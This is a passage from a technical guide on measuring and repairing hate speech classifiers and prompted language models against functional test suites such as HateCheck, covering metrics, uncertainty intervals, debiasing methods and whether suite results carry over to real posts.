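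A prompted language model can output a confidence score along with its label, but that score may be a poor basis for a threshold. In Wang and Song's tests, 84% of MiniMax's errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, so sending only answers below that level to a human reviewer would have missed most of the errors.

### Fixing the prompt and the version

A language model's score also depends on how the tester asks the question, and even the answer format can matter. Das and colleagues gave ChatGPT a definition and asked for "Yes" or "No", while Wang and Song asked for a label, a confidence score and a reason. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a model on 36 English datasets and found that it was substantially better at choosing among several classes when it answered with a letter instead of the class's name.

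Paschalides and colleagues ran seven models on HateCheck with and without the suite's definition and descriptions of the labels. Adding them changed 2.8% to 16% of answers, depending on the model. The effect on macro F1 ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.8.

Splitting the question had a larger effect on Decider, a small open model. It scored 73.0 when asked directly whether each text was hate speech. When it was asked separately whether the text targeted a protected group and whether it was abusive, and a text counted as hateful only if both answers were yes, its score fell to 39.0 because it caught 17% of the hateful cases instead of 76%. A tester should therefore publish the full prompt and use the same one for every model being compared.

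The model's version needs recording too. Paschalides and colleagues listed the exact checkpoint for models they ran themselves. A hosted model can change while keeping its name, so the date of the run is the best available record. Wang and Song give their run dates as 24–25 September 2026.

A test suite can also have more than one version. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* used all 3,901 cases from HateCheck's first draft, including the 173 that Röttger and colleagues removed after annotation. Its scores measure nearly the same thing as scores on the final 3,728 cases, but the two sets are not strictly comparable.

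### Counting refusals

Refusals can be rare overall and still distort one test's result. In 2023, ChatGPT gave no label for 3.5% of all Arabic cases, but for 28.1% of the Arabic cases that abuse individuals. Das and colleagues counted the unlabelled cases as wrong and reported 37.5% accuracy on that test. Leaving them out would raise accuracy to 52%, from well below random guessing to slightly above it.

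Mistral refused to answer so often that *A Modular Taxonomy* used software that restricts a model's output to permitted answers. Every case then gets a label, but a platform that runs the model without such software would still get refusals.

### Why 68.8% can be a bad score

HateCheck has 2,563 hateful cases and 1,165 harmless ones. A classifier that flagged everything as hateful would be right on 68.8% of them, more than either BERT model got right in the original experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each classifier and for two hypothetical ones that always give the same label. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hateful and harmless columns.

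| Classifier | All cases | Hateful | Harmless | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 68.8 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| BERT A | 63.2 | 75.5 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| BERT B | 60.2 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Perspective | 76.6 | 89.5 | 48.2 | 68.9 |
| SiftNinja | 33.2 | 9.0 | 86.6 | 47.8 |
| Flags nothing | 31.2 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

BERT A has a higher total than BERT B only because it flags more texts and most of the suite is hateful. BERT B is slightly ahead on balanced accuracy, and both models did a little better than guessing by that measure, which isn't clear from the totals.

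A classifier that flags every HateCheck case gets an F1 of 81.5 for the hateful class and 0 for the harmless class, for a macro F1 of 40.7. BART, an older language model that Paschalides and colleagues included for comparison, got the same score. A classifier that flags nothing gets a macro F1 of 23.8. DistilBERT scored close to that, at 27, after training on social media comments, so it probably missed most of the hateful cases.

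Some researchers report F1 for the hateful class alone, where the baseline is much higher. On SGHateCheck's Singlish cases, Tan and colleagues report an F1 of 82.2 for Amazon's moderation system and 81.8 for Google's. If SGHateCheck has about the same share of hateful cases as HateCheck, both systems did about as well as one that flags everything. OpenAI's moderation model scored 89.6 in Singlish but only 3.8 in Tamil, where it must have missed nearly all the hateful cases.

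An overall score also depends on how many cases the suite has for each behaviour. HateCheck's tests range from 30 to 189 cases. Perspective was right on 48.2% of all harmless cases, but its average score across the 11 harmless tests was 55.3%. The average is higher because the tests on which it did worst, negated hate and counter-speech, have more cases than most. Neither figure reflects how often these behaviours occur on a platform, so a tester should state whether a score weights cases or tests equally.

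### How a serious fault disappears in the total

Hy4 missed hateful statements about women in 30 templates while recognising the same sentences about other groups. Those 30 cases are 0.8% of the suite and 1.2% of its hateful cases, so missing them lowered Hy4's balanced accuracy by only about 0.6 points, from about 96.5% to 95.9%.

A classifier with far worse faults could still get a respectable total. One that missed all 325 hateful template sentences about women but made no other mistakes would have a balanced accuracy of 93.7%, about two points below Hy4. One that flagged all 81 reclaimed slurs but was otherwise perfect would score 96.5%, about the same as the best of the four models that Wang and Song tested. Testers therefore need to publish the results for each test and each group alongside the total.

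### How much uncertainty a small test leaves

Breaking the total down leaves fewer cases behind each figure, so chance matters more. HateCheck's test of harmless words that resemble slurs has only 30 cases. If a classifier gets 27 right, its accuracy is 90%, but a somewhat better or worse classifier could easily have got the same result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values:

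(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 27 out of 30, the interval runs from about 74% to 97%. In the original experiments, BERT B got 21 of these 30 cases right, BERT A got 20 and Perspective got 19. These differences are too small to justify preferring one classifier to another on this behaviour.

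With 100 cases the interval is narrower but still wide. *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares systems for supervising language models, gives an interval of 71% to 87% for a detection rate of 80% on 100 texts. Most of its systems judged each text five times, but its intervals correctly treat the sample as 100 texts, not 500, because repeated judgments show how stable an answer is without adding new texts.

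### Why 140 cases may amount to 20

A typical HateCheck test has 140 cases, made by filling in 20 templates for each of seven identity groups. The cases are not independent, because a classifier that gets one version of "[IDENTITY] belong in a zoo" wrong may get all seven wrong.

Suppose a classifier gets 126 of the 140 cases right. If the cases are independent, the Wilson interval is 84% to 94%. But if all 14 mistakes come from two of the 20 templates, the classifier has in effect passed 18 of 20 sentences, which gives an interval of 70% to 97%. The correct interval is usually wider than the first and narrower than the second, because a classifier often, but not always, gives the same answer to every version of a template.

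Resampling whole templates takes account of this:

1. Draw 20 templates at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all seven cases from each drawn template and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat thousands of times and keep the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Paschalides and colleagues did this for HateCheck with 10,000 repetitions. Each time, they recalculated the difference between two models, or two prompts, on the same cases. This is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because it removes the variation that comes from some sentences being hard for both models.

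Wang and Song resampled templates when they compared groups, but resampled individual cases for balanced accuracy. Their balanced accuracy intervals for all four models, including 96.0% to 97.3% for DeepSeek, are therefore probably too narrow, so the small differences between the models are weak evidence for ranking them.

Resampling can't show the uncertainty in a perfect score, because every resample also gives 100%. The Wilson formula still gives a usable interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for a perfect score on 20 templates, counting each template once. ChatGPT got 100% on many of the English tests in 2023, but such a score doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in ten on new sentences.

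### What 29 tests do to chance findings

The more tests a suite has, the more likely it is that at least one will show a difference by chance. Suppose a developer compares two equally good versions of a classifier on 29 tests and calls a difference on any test significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%.

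The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.17% per test here. Paschalides and colleagues used it for each set of comparisons. It prevents most false alarms but makes real faults harder to confirm. For 27 correct answers out of 30, the corrected interval would run from about 62% to 98%.

A developer who suspects in advance that, for example, a new version handles negation worse can test that one behaviour without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the suspicion comes from the results themselves, the best check is to write new cases for the behaviour and run those. The tester would learn more from a few dozen new templates than from further analysis of the old ones.

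### Scores for pairs of texts

Some researchers score edited texts in pairs, using joint accuracy, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both versions correctly. This measure often adds little information, although it looks stricter because it can't exceed the accuracy on either version.

If errors on the two versions were independent, joint accuracy would be the product of the two accuracies. Wang and Song checked this on the film reviews that crowd workers had rewritten to reverse the verdict. DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited reviews, which gives a product of 87.9%. The observed joint accuracy was 87.7%. For the BERT model that Gardner and colleagues tested on film reviews in 2020, the product was 79.0% and the observed figure was 77.8%. In both cases, the product was within about a percentage point of the observed joint accuracy.

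*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) works out which joint accuracies are possible for a given overall accuracy. If a model gets *a* answers right across *n* pairs, it can get both answers right in at most *a*/2 pairs. It must get both right in at least *a* − *n* pairs, because each wrong answer spoils at most one pair.

For example, suppose a classifier is tested on five pairs and gets eight of the ten answers right. Its two errors are either in the same pair, which leaves four pairs fully correct, or in different pairs, which leaves three. There are 45 ways to place two errors among ten answers, and only five of them put both in the same pair.

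Johnson and Marasović define relative consistency as the probability that an equally accurate classifier, with its errors placed at random, would have at most as many fully correct pairs as the classifier being tested. In the example, four correct pairs give a relative consistency of 100%, and three give 40/45, or 89%. Even the worst arrangement of errors scores high with so few pairs, so the measure is informative only with larger samples.

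In one example with 100 pairs, classifier A gets 130 of 200 answers right and 45 pairs fully right, while classifier B gets 150 answers and 55 pairs right. B is clearly more useful, but its relative consistency is only 37%, compared with 93% for A. If each classifier's correct answers were spread at random across the pairs, A would get about 42 pairs fully right and B about 56, so only A beats chance.

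Relative consistency also separates models with similar joint accuracy. In results that Gardner and colleagues published in 2020, a grammar parser and a reading comprehension model both got about 17% of pairs fully right. The parser was right on 55% of individual texts and the reading model on 40%. Johnson and Marasović calculated a relative consistency of almost zero for the parser and 98% for the reading model.

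Their calculation assumes that all texts are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Wang and Song multiplied the two separate accuracies, which at least allows for the edited versions being harder as a group.

### When errors come in pairs

Wang and Song also measured the correlation between errors within a pair. The coefficient, φ, is 0 if an error on one version says nothing about the other and 1 if the classifier always gets both right or both wrong:

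φ = (joint accuracy − a₁a₂) ÷ √(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies on the two versions. On the film reviews, φ stayed within 0.10 of zero. On HateCheck's label-preserving pairs, it was 0.55 for Hy4, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.72. Each of these pairs contains a plain statement and a version with altered spelling, and when the statement was about women, Hy4 often missed both.

Joint accuracy barely reflected this. Hy4's was only 0.7 percentage points above the product of the separate accuracies. The gap could not have been large, because the figures imply that Hy4 was wrong on little more than 1% of these texts. If two versions each have an error rate of 1.3%, joint accuracy is 97.4% when the errors are independent and 98.7% when they match perfectly, a difference of only 1.3 points. For a very accurate model, then, a joint accuracy close to the product is not evidence that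 the errors are independent.

At such error rates, a φ of 0.55 means that when Hy4 misses the plain statement, it also misses the altered version more than half the time. Better spelling recognition would not fix those errors. MiniMax's φ was 0.33, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.62, so its errors on the two versions may be unrelated.

In label-reversing pairs, a negative φ can indicate the opposite fault. Suppose half of the originals are hateful and half are harmless, and a classifier flags everything. It gets exactly one text right in every pair. Both accuracies are 50%, so their product is 25%, but the joint accuracy is 0 and φ is −1. If every original were hateful, the accuracies would be 100% and 0%, and φ would be undefined. A tester should therefore check how the pairs are ordered before interpreting φ.

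### When every model makes the same mistake

Different models can also fail on the same cases. All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 HateCheck cases wrong, when about 2.7 would be expected by chance. They calculated the expected number for each test by multiplying the number of cases by the four models' error rates. For example, in a test with 65 cases, four models that are each wrong on 20% would all be wrong on 65 × 0.2⁴ cases, or about 0.1. The observed total is 9.5 times the expected total, with an interval of 5.7 to 15.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

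This method accounts for some behaviours being harder than others, but not for a few unusually hard sentences within a test, which could also produce shared errors. A difference in definition is still the better explanation, because "She should be killed", one of the shared errors, isn't hard to understand.

The 24 shared errors on abuse of individuals or unprotected targets lower each model's balanced accuracy by about one point, which is more than missing 30 statements about women lowers Hy4's. The tester can report the score with and without these disputed cases, provided people have read them and agreed that the definition caused the errors.

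Deleting every case that all the models get wrong would be a mistake. In the original experiments, both BERT models and Perspective got at least 87% of the negated hate wrong. Removing the sentences that all three got wrong would have hidden one of HateCheck's most important findings. The tester would not have seen the problem from the ratio either. At those error rates, one would expect all three classifiers to get about 98 of the 133 sentences wrong, so even a very large number of shared errors would look normal.

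### Overall scores from 2021 to 2026

The best balanced accuracy on the English suite was about 69% in the original experiments. ChatGPT reached 89.2% in 2023. Das and colleagues call this figure a macro F1, but their results for the separate tests show that it is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful cases (99.7%) and harmless ones (78.6%). The macro F1 would be about 91.5%, so comparing the 89.2% with other researchers' macro F1 scores would understate ChatGPT's performance.

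The figures for other languages also appear to be accuracies. If so, ChatGPT's balanced accuracy was 87.1% in Portuguese, 82.7% in Mandarin, 71.6% in Arabic and 67.3% in Hindi. In Hindi, it correctly classified 96.3% of the hateful cases but only 38.3% of the harmless ones.

In 2026, Ng and colleagues also found large differences between languages. The table gives F1 scores for four of the twelve models they tested without fine-tuning, and the average for all twelve. The scores appear to be macro F1, because a model that flagged nearly everything would get about 80 on the hateful class alone.

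| Language | o3 | Gemini | Gemma | DeepSeek | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89.0 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Tagalog | 82.6 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| Thai | 80.2 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Vietnamese | 87.6 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Malay | 85.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| Mandarin | 83.3 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| Singlish | 83.1 | 79.9 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
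| Tamil | 86.0 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 69.1 |

No language is the hardest for every model. Tagalog has the lowest average, but o3 did worst in Thai and Gemini in Mandarin. In Ng and colleagues' results, Vietnamese has the highest average of the eight languages, although they name it as a weak point in their introduction and suggest that its tones may be the reason.

The strongest models of 2026 score close to the maximum on the English suite. GPT-6 Sol's macro F1 of 97.6 corresponds to roughly 75 or 80 errors in 3,728 cases. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97.4, a difference of about half a dozen cases. At this level, a few dozen cases with disputed labels can determine which model ranks first.

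Strong results no longer require the most expensive models. Jev, a hosted model that chooses among listed answers, scored 96.0 at about 3% of GPT-6 Sol's price. CoPE, an open model with 9 billion parameters trained to apply written policies, scored 93.6. But a recent model can still score poorly, as Qwen3.5-2B did with 48.3.

The table below gives results on the English suite, in percent. The 2021 figures and ChatGPT's macro F1 are calculated from published accuracies, and a dash marks a figure missing from the published results. "Definition" shows whether the prompt included a definition of hate speech. The 2025 scores come from the 3,901-case draft. Balanced accuracy and macro F1 can differ by several points for the same answers, so figures shouldn't be ranked across the two columns.

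| System | Year | Definition | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | – | – | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| BERT A | 2021 | No prompt | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT B | 2021 | No prompt | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| Perspective | 2021 | No prompt | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| SiftNinja | 2021 | No prompt | 47.8 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2023 | Yes | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 2025 | No | – | 72 |
| Mistral | 2025 | No | – | 79 |
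| Llama-3 | 2025 | No | – | 85 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2026 | No | 96.6 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | No | 96.5 | – |
| Hy4 Preview | 2026 | No | 95.9 | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | No | 95.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2026 | Yes | – | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2026 | Yes | – | 78.2 |
| CoPE | 2026 | Yes | – | 93.6 |
| Jev | 2026 | Yes | – | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | Yes | – | 97.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2026 | Yes | – | 97.6 |

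## Repairing a classifier that fails

A repair aimed at the wrong cause can make a classifier worse, so the developer should look at how the errors are spread across the suite before changing anything.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all errors are of one type, in most tests and for every group | Threshold | Try other thresholds on labelled texts outside the suite |
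| Errors cluster in abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, and other good models make the same ones | Definition | Compare the classifier's categories or instructions with the suite's definition |
| One behaviour fails for every group while plain hate passes | Missing training data | Search the training data for that behaviour, with both labels |
| Errors follow one word or group through otherwise identical sentences | A learned link between the word and a label | Swap or remove the word and compare the scores |

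A new threshold helps only if the classifier already gives most hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC for negated hate against plain hate is near 0.5, no threshold will separate the two.

Definition problems can be the easiest to fix. Willats and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on HateCheck in 2025. When they counted a flag in any category, the service produced 413 false positives. When they counted only the two hate categories, it produced 23 and still caught all 2,563 hateful cases. Most of the false positives therefore came from the scoring, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

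The last two causes in the table overlap. A classifier may link "gay" with toxicity because its training data contained too few harmless comments with the word. Developers can then add more of these comments or change how the classifier learns from the data it has.

### Three ways to reduce reactions to group names

Garg and colleagues compared three training methods, each of which needs a list of identity terms.

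Masking replaces every listed term with the same marker, which indicates that a text mentions a group but not which one. Versions of a text that differ only in listed terms become identical, so the counterfactual gap between them is zero. But the marker itself can still affect the score. The classifier scored the marker alone at 0.54, enough to be flagged at a threshold of 0.50. Masking also leaves other clues to the group in the text, such as mentions of places of worship.

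Another method adds swapped copies of the training texts and gives each copy the original's label. This is simple, but if the swap is asymmetric, the copy gets the wrong label.

The third method penalises the classifier during training for scoring a text and its swapped versions differently:

total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ average of |g(x) − g(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

Both sums run over the training texts. J is the ordinary loss, which grows as the score f(x) moves away from the correct label y. The logit g(x) is the raw score that the classifier converts into a score between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets how much equal treatment counts compared with correct labels. To save computing time, Garg and colleagues drew one random swapped version of each text instead of averaging over all its swapped versions.

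For example, the ordinary classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. The raw scores are about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The ordinary loss for scoring a harmless sentence at 0.98 is about 3.9. The penalty is twice that loss with λ = 1 and a tenth of it with λ = 0.05.

Garg and colleagues trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms and keeping others back. They measured the gaps on short non-toxic comments from another forum. The last two columns of the table compare error rates on comments that mention different groups, averaged over all pairs of groups.

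| Method | Gap, trained terms | Gap, unseen terms | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped examples | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

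Adding swapped examples barely helped, and on harmless template sentences it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. The penalty with λ = 1 removed 95% of the gap for the terms used in training but only 8% for unseen ones. The classifier had mostly learned to ignore particular words, so a developer would need to list every relevant term and update the list as usage changes.

The AUC on the Wikipedia test comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so it reflected neither the benefit nor the drawback, which was missed toxic comments. With λ = 5, asymmetric swaps account for only 27 of the 83 new misses, so about two thirds need another explanation. Strong penalties also made false positive rates more equal between groups but miss rates less equal.

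Garg and colleagues tried to avoid the asymmetric cases by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier had learned to represent the identity terms almost identically, so it could no longer distinguish them in toxic comments either. The mildest penalty, λ = 0.05, looks like the best compromise in the table because it halved the gap for trained terms without making miss rates less equal.

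### Training on cases like those in the suite

These methods address a classifier's reactions to group names but don't help if it misreads negation or counter-speech. The obvious remedy for those errors is more training examples. Röttger and colleagues suggested that HateCheck's users could build training cases similar to the tests their model had failed. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes this advice along with its caveat that the new data might introduce other biases.

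In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on the same two tweet collections as in the original HateCheck experiments, then on half of HateCheck. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose sharply. This is weak evidence of a repair, because a random split puts near-identical sentences in both halves, such as "I hate Muslims" in the training half and "I hate women" in the test half.

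To find out whether the gains carried over to anything new, they repeated the training while holding back part of the suite:

- **One group at a time.** Accuracy on the unseen group rose significantly. The classifier had still seen the same templates with other groups in the slot, so this was the easiest version of the test.
- **One behaviour at a time.** Accuracy on the unseen behaviour also rose significantly, but by less.
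- **One whole class of behaviours at a time.** Accuracy on the unseen class did not improve, and fell slightly.

Most of the improvement that carried over to tests left out of training seems to have stayed within a class. When only one negation test was left out, training on the other could still help. A classifier trained on every class except negation therefore can't be expected to improve on negation.

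The classifier's performance on real tweets fell significantly after the extra training. One harmless tweet, typed with spaces between the letters, asked for a scholarship. The classifier gave the correct label a probability of 98% before the training and 1% afterwards. All of HateCheck's cases with altered spellings are hateful, so the classifier had learned to treat spaced-out letters as a sign of hate. Some of the training also transferred usefully. The classifier learned to recognise a hateful tweet that called men disgusting, although HateCheck has no cases about men.

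A follow-up study of other language tasks, Luz de Araujo and Roth's *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), trained models on test suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate question detection and reading comprehension. When the reading comprehension model was trained on suite cases alone, its share of exactly correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. It answered some of these questions with only the first word of the passage or a full stop. The published combined score implies that it still passed about nine in ten of the suite's tests.

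Mixing ordinary examples into the second round of training prevented the collapse, and the reading model answered 83.4% of ordinary questions correctly. Results on unseen classes were still mixed. A score combining ordinary accuracy with the pass rate on unseen classes rose from 72.9 to 80.4 for sentiment and from 74.7 to 75.9 for duplicate questions, but fell from 67.6 to 63.5 for reading.

They also found that training a model on one half of a contrast can make it worse on the other half. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names reversed, while "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one kind of question tends to treat both kinds the same way. For the same reason, a developer who adds "No immigrant deserves to suffer" as a harmless example should also add "Immigrants deserve no respect" as a hateful one. Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against using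 the methods then available to train on test suites.

### Training on edited pairs

Counterfactually augmented data seems better suited to repair, because people create it by changing real training texts as little as possible. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) compares classifiers trained on original texts with classifiers trained on a mixture of originals and edited versions whose labels had changed. It tests them on HateCheck and on tweets that mention groups or use gendered words. The table gives the results for BERT.

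| Task | Test texts | False positives: originals only | False positives: with edits | Missed: originals only | Missed: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Hate speech | Tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism | HateCheck cases with gendered words | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Sexism | Tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |

The edited data reduced misses in every row but increased false positives in three of the four. A developer who checked the classifier only on HateCheck would have seen both kinds of error fall by more than half and would not have known that false positives on tweets had increased.

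The kind of edit probably explains much of this. Suppose an editor makes "Women are useless" harmless by changing it to "Umbrellas are useless". The hostile word stays and the group's name goes, so the classifier learns that "women" made the sentence sexist. Changing it to "Women are brilliant" instead teaches the classifier that "useless" did. On HateCheck, classifiers trained on edits to identity or gendered words had the highest false positive rates. In the hate speech data, 55% of the edits changed words expressing emotion, which may be why the hate speech classifier learned to accept sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues recommend mixing kinds of edit, and for hate speech a mixture reduced false positives on HateCheck without lowering macro F1.

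### Fine-tuning on ordinary posts

A developer can avoid overfitting to a suite by training on real posts and using the suite only as a test. Ng and colleagues did this with nine open language models, using up to 5,000 labelled social media posts from each of nine datasets. Comparing their published F1 scores before and after training on the template-based cases gives these changes:

| Language | Models that improved, of nine | Average change in F1 |
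|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 8 | +7.5 |
| Tamil | 9 | +6.4 |
| Vietnamese | 9 | +5.8 |
| Singlish | 7 | +5.1 |
| Thai | 7 | +2.6 |
| Malay | 6 | +0.7 |
| Indonesian | 3 | −1.8 |
| Mandarin | 2 | −5.4 |

Most of the biggest gains were in models that had started with low scores. In Tagalog, SEA-LION rose from 58 to 74, while Gemma, already at 77, rose by three points.

Ng and colleagues attribute losses in Indonesian, Thai and Malay to training data with too few hateful posts. This fits Indonesian, where 29% of the training posts were hateful. It fits Thai and Malay less well, because most models improved in both. It can't explain Mandarin, which had the largest losses even though exactly half of its training posts were hateful. They also suggest a shortage of disguised spellings, which is a more plausible explanation for Mandarin. A developer could test this by adding such spellings to the training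 data, in both harmless and hateful posts, and retraining.

Ng and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced false positives overall but made several models worse at detecting implicit derogation and hate expressed through pronouns. In Indonesian, models also got worse at detecting hate phrased as a negated positive statement. Ng and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning posts, which contained plenty of open hate but few examples of these forms. More data of the same kind would probably not fix these errors.

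### Changing the instructions

With a prompted language model, the developer can change the instructions without training. The change is quick to make and easy to reverse, but it needs the same testing as retraining.

Editing the policy works well when the fault is a missing rule. Willats and colleagues added Trump voters, furries and homeless people to the protected groups in their system's written policy, and the system reached an F1 of 0.97 on attacks against them and harmless contrasts. But after they exempted furries, the system missed more attacks on Trump voters, and its accuracy on harmless sentences about them fell from 85% to 75%, although the policy on Trump voters had not changed. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy were the cause. After editing the rule for one group, the developer has to rerun the tests for every group.

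Explanations and examples can help with a specific confusion. Gligorić and colleagues greatly reduced how often GPT-4 wrongly flagged counter-speech by explaining the difference between using and mentioning hateful words. General definitions are less dependable. The definition that Wang and Song added did not close Hy4's gap for women, and it worsened the model's results for immigrants.

Another approach breaks the decision into smaller questions. Girón and colleagues put ten yes/no questions to a language model separately, such as whether the text dehumanises a group, whether it contains a threat, and whether the speaker endorses the message rather than merely quoting it. A small decision tree, trained on labelled posts, then classifies the text from the ten answers. On HateCheck, this raised the AUC of all eight models they tested by 0.02 to 0.12. Mistral 24B, for example, rose from 0.877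 to 0.956.

The questions may not account for all of the improvement, because each came with a short explanation and worked examples, which the direct prompt lacked, and the tree had learned from labelled data. Paschalides and colleagues had the opposite result with Decider, whose score collapsed when they split the task into two questions and required a yes to both. Under a fixed rule like that, one wrong "no" causes a hateful text to be missed, whereas a trained tree can give less weight to a question the model answers badly.

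Fine-tuning the same models usually worked even better, giving the higher AUC on HateCheck in 19 of 24 comparisons across three training datasets. But its results were less predictable. Mistral 24B's AUC fell to 0.524, barely better than chance, after fine-tuning on HateXplain, whereas the version with ten questions and a tree trained on the same posts reached 0.947.

The main advantage of separate questions for repair is that errors are easier to trace. If the system flags "You have to stop calling immigrants scum", the developer can see whether the model misclassified the speaker's attitude or the tree did not use a correct answer. However, each text requires ten model calls, which took between 0.2 and 2.7 seconds on the hardware Girón and colleagues used.

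### A safe procedure

Whatever the repair, the developer needs evidence from cases that played no part in it.

1. **Set test material aside first.** Keep back some templates from every behaviour, at least one whole class of behaviours, and several identity terms. Split the suite by template, so that no held-back sentence appears in training with a different group in the slot.
2. **Start with the cheapest repair that fits the diagnosis.** Check which categories count as hate, then the threshold, then the instructions, and only then retrain.
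3. **Train on contrasts.** For each new hateful example, add a harmless one with similar wording. Include harmless texts with unusual spellings, and mix the new examples with ordinary posts.
4. **Retest more than the failed behaviour.** Run the held-back cases, every group and a labelled sample of real posts, and compare the results with those of the old version.
5. **Report false positives and misses separately.** Decide in advance how large an increase in either would rule out the repair.
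6. **Replace test cases that have guided a decision.** If the developer adjusts the repair after seeing the held-back results, those cases are no longer a fair test.

The limits in step 5 should account for how rare hate is. On tweets mentioning groups, Sen and colleagues' edited data cut BERT's miss rate by 20 percentage points and raised its false positive rate by 7. In 10,000 such tweets of which 100 were hateful, the repaired classifier would catch 20 more hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 690 more harmless ones. A platform with enough human reviewers to check flagged posts might accept that, but one that removes posts automatically probably should not.

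## Whether results on a suite carry over to real posts

A classifier that fails a functional test has a weakness, but one that passes may still have weaknesses that the test sentences did not reveal. Perspective caught all 133 direct threats in HateCheck, which come from 19 templates. That rules out a general inability to recognise threats, but Perspective could still miss a threat that never names the group or that makes sense only as a reply. Röttger and colleagues call this limit "negative predictive power" and consider it a misuse of HateCheck to make broad claims about a model because it passed.

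Failures also need checking against real posts, because a serious fault matters little if the sentences that trigger it are rare. At least one of HateCheck's main findings recurs outside the suite: models flag posts that mention hate speech without endorsing it. Tonneau and colleagues read the harmless tweets that models had ranked as most hateful in their random sample. Many were of this kind, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". In *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers sorted a sample of the five commercial services' false positives by apparent cause, and counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% at each service.

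### Do the best systems on a suite also do best on real posts?

*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) compared BERT-style classifiers fine-tuned on labelled posts with prompted multilingual language models, such as Llama, Aya and Qwen, in languages other than English. The prompted models had no training for the task beyond a few examples in some prompts. The fine-tuned classifiers scored higher on five of eight ordinary datasets, but the prompted models scored higher on all seven functional suites. In Spanish, the fine-tuned classifier scored 82.8 on the ordinary dataset, compared with 68.9 for the prompted model, but 67.9 on the suite, compared with 87.4.

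The fine-tuned classifiers had an advantage on the ordinary datasets because their training and test posts came from the same collections. Their suite scores in Hindi, Arabic and French were only 23 to 27, about what a classifier that flags almost nothing would get, so those scores are little evidence about individual behaviours such as negation. Most of the prompted models were small and dated from 2024, so newer ones might do better on real posts.

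Tonneau and colleagues' random tweets are a fairer test, because neither kind of system had trained on them. The table gives average precision in percent. "Prompted" is the better of Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, and "open" is the best publicly available classifier trained to detect hate speech.

| Language | HateCheck: prompted | HateCheck: open | HateCheck: Perspective | Tweets: prompted | Tweets: open | Tweets: Perspective |
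|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 77.6 | 76.9 | 89.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| English | 88.5 | 82.2 | 95.1 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| French | 84.9 | 89.9 | 96.9 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 37.7 |
| German | 86.0 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
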